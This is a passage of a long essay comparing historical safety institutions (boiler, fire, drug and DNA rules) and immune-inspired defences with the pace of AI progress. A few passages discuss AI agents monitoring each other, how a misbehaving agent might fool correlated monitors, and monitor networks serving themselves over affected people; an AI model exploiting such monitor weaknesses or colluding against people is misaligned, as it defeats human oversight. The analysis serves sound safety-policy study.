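People were still adding important protections almost a century later. In 1975 the code began to require home bathrooms to have a device that cuts the power when current leaks, for example through someone's body. *Download the GFCI Code Book*, from the electrical safety charity ESFI, reports that electrocutions in the United States fell from about 1,101 a year in the 1970s to 246 a year in the 2010s as this requirement spread to other rooms. Other changes to appliances and wiring probably account for some of that fall.

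### Steam boilers in three countries

Steam boilers allow a better comparison, because France, Britain and the United States each dealt with the same machine differently. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* describes how France began regulating boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident there. Its government had heard about explosions in Britain and the United States. France also had only about 200 steam engines, so the rules disturbed few owners. Britain already had thousands when its government rejected a safety standard for steamboat boilers in 1817. France partly escaped the Collingridge dilemma by watching a country that had adopted the technology earlier.

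From 1828 the French rules used an equation to set the minimum thickness of a boiler's walls, *t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3, where *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the maximum working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick. State mining engineers inspected each boiler once a year, from the outside.

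British factory owners had no such law, but from 1859 they could buy insurance against explosions. The insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, including once on the inside, and looked for corrosion and wear, which they thought more dangerous than faulty construction. One company charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and only 3 for insuring it. In the 1860s France and Britain both had about 6 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, while boilers inspected by the British insurers had about 2. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

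France abolished its thickness rule in 1865, and French owners began to form inspection associations on a British model. For 1882 to 1892, Fressoz gives 4.8 explosions per 10,000 boilers in France, 4.9 in the United Kingdom, 2.2 in Germany and 20 in the United States. France's early start had therefore given it no lasting advantage over Britain, but both had far lower rates than the United States, which had neither state safety standards for boilers on land nor widespread insurance. Some of the American explosions also happened because many sawmills in remote forests ran on poor machinery.

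Early rules worked better for gas lighting. Paris had much sounder gas tanks than London, where one company stored gas in old beer barrels. London did not set up a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872. But the French government also approved an enormous gas tank in central Paris that its neighbours wanted removed. Because the tank was already built, the government wrote standards that it could meet, and those standards then made it easier to put such tanks in other French cities.

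The most careful measurement of a safety law's effect comes from American steamboats. Congress passed its first law on their boilers in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people. The law did not specify what inspectors should check, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. In 1852, a second law created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. Its inspectors licensed engineers and tested every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

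Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the effects of both laws on western rivers such as the Mississippi. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, but explosions per million person-miles still fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.0079 in 1852 as mechanics improved pumps, gauges and boilers. In 1853, the first full year of the new law, the rate dropped to 0.0022. From the earlier trend, they estimated that without the law the rate would have been 0.0095 in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860, when the actual rate was again 0.0022. The actual rate was therefore 77% below the estimate in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, which suggests that the law brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

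Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government did more good by paying for research. Between 1831 and 1836 it funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about explosions. Few people on the rivers learned of the results, because the institute printed only 500 copies of the report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

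Factory boilers on land went much longer without a standard. The United States had 159 boiler explosions in 1880, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state published boiler rules in 1908, and ASME published a national code in 1915, which 49 states have since adopted at least in part. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding", but gives no accident rates to support this.

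### Drug safety

American drug law shows that a legislature can act quickly after a disaster if it already has a bill before it. Reformers had been trying since 1933 to replace a weak 1906 law. In September 1937 the Tennessee company S. E. Massengill began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and that the law did not require toxicity tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

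The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. If the label had read "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, adds that the public outcry both got the bill passed and changed it. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

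This requirement later helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, judged the safety studies incomplete and kept asking for more evidence. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. But the protection had a large gap. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

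An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA might well have eventually approved thalidomide. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law Congress passed in 1962 would not have kept the drug off the market. They may be right that the tests of the time would have missed the harm. If so, the FDA's review helped mainly by delaying the drug until other countries had discovered the harm. Such a delay protects nobody if every country adopts a product at once. Congress also had earlier work to build on when it passed the 1962 law, since Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years.

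### Acting before anyone was hurt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might, for example, put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria able to live in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

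The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and banned the most worrying experiments. Only institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, although many companies did so voluntarily.

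The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Researchers had by then tested some of the original fears. For instance, they gave mice bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. Early rules do not always become entrenched, and in this case it helped that the NIH could revise its guidelines without a new statute, because Congress had considered several bills on the subject and passed none.

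Asilomar is weaker evidence that precautions prevent harm. No recombinant organism from this research is known to have caused an illness, but later experiments suggest that much of the feared danger never existed. The scientists also left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents examined the risks.

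The ozone treaty addressed a danger that turned out to be real. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss and before anyone could count the resulting skin cancers. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, then used the treaty's procedure for revisions to require a phase-out. In a 2022 United Nations assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

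### Comparing the cases

The lags below run from the first clear harm, or from the first public warning if nobody had yet been harmed, to the first protection that covered most of the problem. Other reasonable choices of date would change these lags, as they would Ogburn's figures for industrial accidents.

| Technology | First harm or warning | Working protection | Lag | Did a disaster come first? | Main designers | What happened to the harm |
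|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Antiquity | London building rules, 1667; US exits code, 1927 | Millennia | Yes: London, 1666; Triangle factory, 1911 (146 deaths) | Parliament; NFPA | US deaths per 100,000 people: 9.13 in 1913, 1.04 in 2018 |
| Electric wiring, US | Fires, 1881 | Insurers' rules, 1881; national code, 1897 | 16 years to the national code | Many fires, no single decisive one | Insurers, engineers, manufacturers | Electrocutions a year: 1,101 in the 1970s, 246 in the 2010s |
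| Boilers, France | Explosions abroad by 1817 | National rules, 1823 | About 6 years | Only abroad | Academy of Sciences | 4.8 explosions per 10,000 boilers in 1882–92 (UK 4.9) |
| Steamboat boilers, US | Explosions by 1816 | Act of 1852 | 36 years | Yes, repeatedly | Congress | Explosions per million person-miles: 0.0079 in 1852, 0.0022 in 1853 |
| Factory boilers, US | 159 explosions in 1880, many earlier | ASME code, 1915 | At least 35 years | Yes: Brockton, 1905 (58 deaths) | Engineers | No before-and-after rate |
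| New drugs, US | Elixir deaths, 1937; reform bill, 1933 | Act of 1938 | 8 months from the deaths, 5 years from the bill | Yes: more than 100 deaths | Congress, FDA | Thalidomide: about 17 affected births, against more than 10,000 worldwide |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' warnings, 1973–74 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 to 3 years | No | Scientists, NIH | No known illness |
| CFCs and ozone | Warning, 1974; Antarctic loss, 1985 | Treaty signed 1987, in force 1989 | 15 years from the warning | Visible damage, no proven mass harm to people | Governments | Slow recovery under way |

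The history of fire, boiler and drug protections fits a piecemeal account better than one of planned layers. Nobody drew up a general scheme for fire safety that assigned exits to one group and wiring to another. Zaremba partly concedes this by describing institutions as "racing to catch up". But he concludes that people should build AI's protections alongside the technology, and fire is a poor model for that. Recombinant DNA, ozone and the insurers' wiring rules of 1881 are better models.

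Deaths only partly explain how these protections came about. The *Moselle* disaster led to a law that did not work. Insurers were already paying for electrical fires, so the electrical code came about without a decisive disaster. Deaths did break a political deadlock over drug law, but reformers had already spent years preparing for reform. People designing protections for AI could likewise draft laws and emergency powers before they have the votes to pass them.

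The successful early cases also had favourable conditions. Scientists could name a specific way the harm might happen. Most American researchers who worked with recombinant DNA depended on one public funder, and a fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which makes these companies easier to find and negotiate with. But private investors pay for most of their work, so no government agency can set conditions simply by threatening to withdraw a grant.

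### The limits of historical evidence

These cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of institutions that lasted and disasters that changed the law. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the lead additive for petrol. Leaded petrol is on Nielsen's list of well-intended mistakes, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, and the government did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s. A fair test of whether disasters produce protection would have to include many more cases like this one, as well as forgotten disasters.

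Historians also cannot rerun events without the institution. The steamboat estimate comes closest to doing this, but it assumes that the trend before 1852 would have continued without the law, and better pumps and gauges were spreading just as the law took effect. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness, since France and Britain differed in the price of coal and the number of their engines as well as in their laws. American fire deaths fell so much that protection must have caused some of the decline, but nobody can say how much was due to codes and how much to people giving up cigarettes.

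The most serious difficulty in applying this history to AI is that the older technologies spread slowly. Passenger travel on the western rivers doubled about every five years between 1825 and 1852, so Congress had time to replace the failed law of 1838 before most of the traffic existed. Nearly half of American homes had no electricity in 1925, so electricians wired most of the country after the national code was available. A developer can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day. Even rules written as quickly as the recombinant DNA guidelines would apply to models already in wide use.

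## Deciding what to copy from immune systems and ecosystems

None of those technologies changed as quickly as AI does, so some researchers have looked to biology for better models. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while a human generation lasts more than 20 years, so microbes can evolve far faster than the people they infect. Yet most people survive most infections, including ones they have never had before. Ecosystems persist through droughts and fires with nobody in charge. Immune systems and ecosystems have both inspired proposals for protecting society, and in one case researchers built a working copy and measured its performance.

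### How adaptive immunity works

A person's first defence against microbes is innate immunity, which acts at once. Its cells recognise molecules that many microbes share, such as parts of bacterial cell walls, and swallow whatever carries them. Some bacteria hide these molecules inside a capsule, and viruses mostly lack them. *Principles of innate and adaptive immunity* (Janeway, Travers and Walport, 2001) describes how the body deals with such microbes through a second defence, adaptive immunity, which depends on white blood cells called lymphocytes.

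Each lymphocyte carries one kind of receptor, a molecule that binds to things of a particular shape. The cell makes the gene for its receptor by joining segments of DNA at random. A few hundred segments can produce thousands of different chains, and pairing a thousand chains of one type with a thousand of another would give a million receptors. At any time, a person has lymphocytes with at least 100 million different receptors.

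Some of these random receptors bind to the body's own molecules. Lymphocytes mature in the bone marrow or in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where they meet many of those molecules. Most cells that bind to them strongly die there, a process called negative selection. The surviving cells can bind to a wide variety of things but mostly don't attack the body.

When a microbe enters the body, the few lymphocytes whose receptors fit it multiply. Lymphocytes called B cells release their receptors as antibodies, which attach to the microbe and help other cells destroy it. The genes for these receptors mutate as the B cells multiply, and the cells that bind best outcompete the rest. According to *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*, several rounds of mutation and competition can make the binding up to 10,000 times as strong.

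Most of the new cells die once the microbe has gone, but some survive as memory cells. *Immunological memory*, another chapter of Janeway and colleagues' textbook, explains that a first exposure leaves the body with 10 to 100 times as many B cells able to respond to that microbe. It also describes remote islands where measles infected everybody and then disappeared for years. When the virus returned, only people born since the first epidemic fell ill.

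Immune memory makes the response faster as well as stronger. On first exposure, antibodies take 4 to 7 days to appear and 7 to 10 days to peak, according to the teaching site TeachMePhysiology. On repeat exposure, they appear in 1 to 3 days and peak in 3 to 5. Innate immunity has to contain the infection until antibodies appear, and a person can die in the first week before they help.

The immune system also makes harmful mistakes. In autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes and multiple sclerosis, it attacks healthy cells. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* used medical records and found that 4.6% of the population had been diagnosed with at least one such disease. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* found a rate of 8.6% in German insurance claims. Gallagher's *Autoimmune disorders affect about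 one in ten individuals* describes a British study of 22 million people that found a rate of about 10%. The figures differ partly because the studies used different records and counted different diseases. Even 4.6% is a high error rate for a system that has evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

Immune memory can also misdirect the immune response. People who catch a new strain of influenza tend to make antibodies against the features it shares with the first strain they ever caught, and fewer against its new features. Immunologists call this "original antigenic sin".

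### Natural security and digital immune systems

The American ecologist Raphael Sagarin argued that security agencies should learn from organisms, an approach he called natural security. "Fish don't try to turn sharks into vegetarians", he wrote in *Natural Security for a Variable and Risk-Filled World* (2010). Fish live with sharks by having several ways to avoid them. Sagarin and like-minded researchers wanted agencies to spend less on predicting particular attacks and more on adapting to whatever happens, much as Wildavsky had recommended for technology in general. They also wanted agencies to decentralise and to cooperate with outsiders who could help.

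Some of their examples are persuasive. Ground squirrels call out to warn off birds and mammals, but wave their tails silently at snakes, which cannot hear the calls. If the snake is a pit viper, which senses infrared, they heat their tails as well. By contrast, the US government's colour-coded terrorism warning for air travel stayed at orange for years from August 2006 and named no particular danger, so it gave people no information they could act on.

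Decentralisation worked well in a competition for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. None of the 15 entrants finished the course in 2004, but the teams learned from each other, and five vehicles finished the following year. This success also needed a central body, since DARPA chose the problem, set the course and paid the prize.

Libraries have used similar ideas to protect digital journals. In the LOCKSS system, many libraries keep their own copies of the same material and compare them to find damage. DSHR's Blog (2012), which discusses Sagarin's ideas, explains that the system is designed to behave partly at random. If its operators could predict its behavior exactly, an attacker could too, and could damage many copies at once.

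Another proposal shows how a biological comparison can make weak evidence look stronger. Sagarin and others suggested watching airline passengers for facial expressions that might reveal bad intentions, partly because many social animals are good at reading each other's faces. They admitted that the method's effectiveness was questionable. Animals may recognise anger in a familiar companion, but that gives little reason to expect officials to detect a stranger's plans. The US Transportation Security Administration had already begun a similar programme, which had cost about $900 million by 2013. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better.

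*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for the United States to build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, then detect and contain departures from it before a person notices. One model might watch for abnormal voltages in an electricity grid, and another might check orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens. Nouri wants the government to fund such models, have public and private bodies test them, and help small utilities and schools use them.

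The best evidence for this proposal comes from existing defences. Banks already use anomaly detection to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and email providers use it to catch phishing. Neither system has to work much like an immune cell to be useful. Checking DNA orders against a list of pathogens is also quite different from how the body searches for threats with random receptors, and it can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. A government could accept every part of Nouri's plan without accepting any claim about immunology.

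In 2026 the idea spread to societies of AI agents, in which thousands of AI systems might trade and negotiate with each other too quickly for people to follow. Under one proposal, the agents would monitor each other, and if enough of them flagged the same agent, the network would slow it down, isolate it or shut it off. No monitor would need to be smarter than the agents it watched, because a misbehaving agent would have to fool many monitors at once. But if the monitors all made the same mistakes, fooling many would be little harder than fooling one.

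### A copy that researchers built and tested

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) tested part of this comparison by designing a virus detector based on negative selection in the thymus. The detector would look for anything that did not belong, rather than for known viruses as most antivirus programs of the time did, so it could in principle catch a new virus.

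The program first splits the files it protects into short strings of symbols, which serve as the "self". It then generates random strings and discards any that match the self. The remaining strings become detectors, and if one of them later matches something in the files, the files must have changed. Suppose the protected strings include 0011 but not 0111, and the program has kept 0111 as a detector. If a virus changes 0011 to 0111, the detector matches and the program reports a change. With longer strings, exact matches are too rare to be useful, so the program counts two strings as matching if they have the same symbols in enough consecutive positions.

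The difficulty is that the program may have to discard a huge number of random candidates to get enough detectors. Let Pm be the probability that two random strings match, Ns the number of strings in the self, and Pf the acceptable probability of missing an intruder. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the Ns strings, which has probability (1 − Pm)^Ns. To miss an intruder no more often than Pf, the program needs about −ln(Pf)/Pm surviving detectors. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the number of candidates it has to generate:

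N = −ln(Pf) / (Pm × (1 − Pm)^Ns)

If Pm is 0.01 and Pf is 0.1, the program needs about 230 detectors. With 100 normal strings, 37% of candidates survive, so the program has to generate about 630 candidates. With 1,000 normal strings, only about one candidate in 23,000 survives, so it has to generate about 5.3 million, almost 8,500 times as many.

The designer can avoid most of this increase by making the detectors more selective as the self grows. Forrest and colleagues showed that the number of candidates is smallest when Pm is about 1/Ns. For 1,000 normal strings, that means a Pm of 0.001 and only about 6,260 candidates. But each detector then covers less, so the program needs about 2,300 detectors instead of 230.

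In one of their early tests, 46 detectors protected 128 random strings and detected a change to a single string 84.3% of the time. Real viruses were easier to detect because they changed much more of a file. When a simple virus called Timid infected a program supplied with the DOS operating system, two detectors caught it 73% of the time, and ten caught it in all 100 trials.

In 2001, Kim and Bentley's *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* reported a test of the method on a harder problem, finding intrusions in computer network traffic. They described each connection by 33 features, such as its duration and number of packets. With one fairly general kind of detector, their computer failed to produce a single valid detector in a day. They switched to more selective detectors, which took about 70 seconds each to generate, and made sets of 1,000.

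These detectors caught less than 16% of the connections in each of four simulated intrusions. They also flagged 12.6% of normal connections, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an intrusion. Kim and Bentley calculated that detecting 80% of intrusions would take 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would need about 1,429 years to make. The data covered only 15 to 20 minutes of traffic.

Part of the trouble was that Kim and Bentley had used negative selection to produce effective detectors, which it does not do in the body. The thymus removes dangerous lymphocytes, but the body gets effective ones when the cells that bind a microbe multiply and, in the case of B cells, mutate. Kim and Bentley therefore recommended using negative selection only to filter out bad detectors, and another process to produce good ones.

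A later version of the algorithm used detectors of variable size to keep their number from growing explosively. *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) compared this version with ordinary statistical methods on a standard collection of network data. At its best setting, the algorithm detected an average of 2.66% of attacks. One statistical method detected 99.93% with a false alarm rate that rounded to zero, and another detected 99.78% while flagging 0.05% of normal connections. Nearly 99% of the attacks in the data were attempts to overload a computer, so these high scores may not show how well the methods detect subtler attacks, but all the methods were tested on the same data.

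The immune-inspired program did badly because it stopped too early. It was supposed to add detectors until they covered 99% of the space outside the self, but its estimates of coverage in 41 dimensions were so unreliable that it usually stopped after one or two detectors. *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, by the same researchers, concluded that computer scientists had copied negative selection too naively and that it was unsuitable for detecting network intrusions.

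In *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, Elberfeld and Textor avoided generating detectors one at a time. Their program builds a compressed description of every possible detector that does not match the self, and the time this takes no longer grows exponentially with the size of the self. Textor (2012) then tested the improved method on 14 real data sets in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*. It did slightly better on average than the other techniques, and Textor suggested that the widespread dismissal of negative selection may have been a mistake.

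The artificial immune system became competitive when its designers replaced random search, the part that most resembled the body, with a compressed description of all possible receptors, which no thymus uses. Random search works in the body because roughly a trillion lymphocytes work at once, whereas Kim and Bentley had one desktop computer. The designers kept the task of recognising anything unfamiliar but found a method that suited their own machines.

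Other immune-inspired programs have had mixed results. Garrett surveyed the field, asking whether each type of program worked and whether it was really different from existing methods, and could confidently answer yes to both for only two types. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji credits the 1994 paper with inspiring much research but adds that it also shows how much remains to be done. If the immune system is this hard to copy in software, where researchers can repeat a test thousands of times, governments should be wary of copying it into law.

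### Banks as an ecosystem

Economists had a similar argument about ecosystems after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May compared the network of loans between banks to a food web. May had shown in 1972 that a large ecosystem with random connections is very likely to be unstable unless σ√(SC) is less than 1. Here S is the number of species, C is the proportion of possible links between them that exist, and σ measures the strength of interactions between linked species. If a tenth of the possible links exist, σ must stay below about 0.32 with 100 species and below about 0.16 with 400. Ecologists had often assumed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, and this result showed that it need not.

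Haldane and May used deliberately simple models to study how one bank's failure spreads. When a bank collapses, the banks that lent to it lose money, and any whose losses exceed their capital collapse too. The models also show how banks can make the whole system less safe by reducing their own risk. Each bank is safer if it spreads its money over many kinds of asset, but if every bank does this in the same way, they all hold much the same assets, and a shock large enough to ruin one may ruin them all. Haldane and May recommended that regulators encourage banks to differ from each other and require more capital from large, well-connected banks, which they compared to people who infect unusually many others in an epidemic.

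In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that proposing policy by analogy is risky, while the economist Thomas Lux argued that economics badly needed network theory. Both had a point. A model of lending between banks can be useful whether or not it came from ecology, but its success with food webs is no evidence that it describes banks. Unlike fish in a food web, banks change their behaviour when they hear that trouble is coming. In 2008, banks that feared for each other's solvency stopped lending within days, which changed the network while the crisis was spreading through it. Haldane and May themselves acknowledged that finance often favours size over fitness, since governments rescue the largest banks.

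Later in 2011, international regulators agreed to require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The collapse of Lehman Brothers had already shown how harmful one such failure could be, so the case for the requirement did not depend on food webs. In this debate, ecology was most useful as a source of hypotheses that economists could check against data on banks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

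Biological defences improve through death. The bone marrow and thymus destroy lymphocytes in enormous numbers, and B cells that bind poorly to a microbe die. Over longer periods, natural selection improved the immune system itself because people and animals with worse ones died younger or had fewer offspring. A country cannot improve its hospitals by letting patients die until only the good hospitals remain, and selection among whole societies is very slow, as the estimates from New Guinea showed. People can get some of the benefit by making proposals compete instead. *Mother Nature’s 7 Lessons for a Safer World* (2023), a Nautilus article by Forrest and several biologists and computer scientists, points out that engineers can experiment in real time without waiting for natural selection.

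Immune systems also adapt by trial and error, so Goodin's objection to that method applies to them too. A species can survive an epidemic that kills a tenth of its members because the rest live on, but a society has no other copies of itself to survive a fatal error.

Societies also have no agreed "self" to defend. The thymus can test lymphocytes against samples of the body's own molecules, and nearly all of a body's cells share the same genes and die if the body does. But citizens disagree about which activities are normal or harmful. A new religion, a strike or an unfamiliar business may look foreign to whoever defines the self, so a government with a "social immune system" could easily use it against its critics. AI agents that police each other raise the same problem, since they might keep their own network running smoothly at the expense of the people it affects.

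Normal behaviour can also change too fast for anyone to define it. Forrest and colleagues warned that their method suits data that stay fairly stable. When millions of people start using a new AI model, their working habits, emails and published code may all change within months. A monitor trained on last year's behaviour would then flag much of this year's behaviour, most of it harmless.

A rival theory, the "danger theory" that the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994, may suit society better. It says that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as molecules that injured cells release, and less to whether something is foreign. This would help explain why the body tolerates food and a fetus. A government that followed this principle would look for fraud losses, injuries and failed power stations, and would mostly leave unusual behaviour alone. However, it would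 detect threats later, because some harm has to occur first.

People also have rights that cells lack. An immune cell can kill another cell that seems infected, and a mistake does the body little harm. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in part because it relied on a computer model to choose whom to investigate. Many had to repay sums that ruined them, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A public institution therefore has to give reasons and allow appeals, which makes it slower than an immune response. It can still act quickly when an error is easy to reverse, for instance by holding a suspicious payment for an hour, and take more time over decisions that could make someone lose their home.

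Human attackers can plan, whereas microbes mutate blindly, even if selection can make the results look planned. A person can study a defence, buy a copy to practise on and wait for a holiday weekend to attack. Forrest and colleagues described how an attacker might defeat their own detector by building a virus entirely out of segments of the program it infects. They proposed dividing the program into segments of a different length at each site, so that a virus designed for one site would probably fail at others. An attacker might also provoke the defence into doing the damage, for example by making a hospital's legitimate traffic look malicious so that an automatic system disconnects the hospital.

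*The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer*, an informal essay by Fruit of Preterition, suggests that the body can hold off faster-evolving microbes because it has far more resources than any of them. Its author disclaims expertise in immunology, but the point is reasonable, since a microbe is a single cell and the body devotes whole organs to defeating it. Defenders of a small town's water supply may not have that advantage over a criminal group with a frontier AI model.

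### Lessons with evidence of their own

Several features of immune systems and ecosystems are still worth copying because there is evidence, from outside biology or from systems people manage, that these features help.

Some of the best evidence supports copying diversity. *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports an experiment with thousands of farmers in Yunnan, China. The farmers planted rows of a valuable rice, vulnerable to a fungal disease called blast, among rows of a resistant variety. The vulnerable rice had 94% less severe blast and 89% higher yields than when grown alone. Uniformity worsened an epidemic in the United States in 1970, when most of the country's maize shared a genetic trait that made it vulnerable to one strain of leaf blight. The disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

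Diversity can also make a system easier to attack. If a company uses ten different computer systems and any one of them gives access to all its data, an intruder has ten sets of flaws to choose from. Nautilus describes this as a "weakest link" problem. Diversity therefore protects best when the parts are separate enough that most can keep working after one fails.

Redundancy, or having several parts that can do the same job, is valuable only if the parts fail for different reasons. In one test by Forrest and colleagues, a set of 50 detectors missed a small change to a program 62% of the time. Five independent sets would all miss it only about 9% of the time (0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09), while five identical sets would still miss it 62% of the time.

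Independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain, because programmers working separately found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models have this weakness too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A network of AI agents that monitor each other may therefore be much less protected than the number of monitors suggests, particularly if a few companies trained them all.

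Some of the evidence for memory comes from organisations that launch satellites and other spacecraft. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, found that these organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly than what they learned from successes. It still faded, so an institution that wants to remember an accident has to write down what happened and keep teaching it to new staff.

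An institution can also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last attack, much as a person's first influenza infection can focus later immune responses on features that new strains lack. After British police uncovered a plot in 2006 to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, airports restricted liquids. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger boarded a flight to Detroit with explosive powder hidden in his underwear. The restriction may have prevented other attacks, but it focused the defence on features of the 2006 plot that the next attacker did not need. An institution can reduce this risk by reserving part of its budget for dangers it has not yet faced.

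Bodies and societies both need limits on overreaction. Children born without working regulatory T cells, which restrain other lymphocytes, usually develop severe autoimmune disease in infancy. Public health officials have sometimes lacked a similar restraint. After a soldier died of swine flu in New Jersey in February 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials halted the programme. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Preparing the vaccine was sensible, but the government had no rule for when to stop. It could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

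Automatic defences can do harm faster than any vaccination programme can. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, though no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at once. Afterwards the company said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines before it could reach the rest.

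## Matching the speed of institutions to the speed of AI

CrowdStrike acted too fast, but most public institutions are too slow, taking months or years to act. A society that wants protection from AI can speed up its institutions, slow AI's progress, or do some of each. How much it needs to do depends on the gap between the two speeds.

### How much AI changes while an institution acts

A common measure of AI's speed is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models.

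*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

The horizon doubles every 3.6 months. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and the horizon grows about 1.1-fold in that time. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, and in that time the horizon grows 32-fold. If a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement, the horizon grows about 1,000-fold, from 27 hours to more than 13 years of full-time work.

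That last figure is not a forecast, because the trend may not last three years, and it could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

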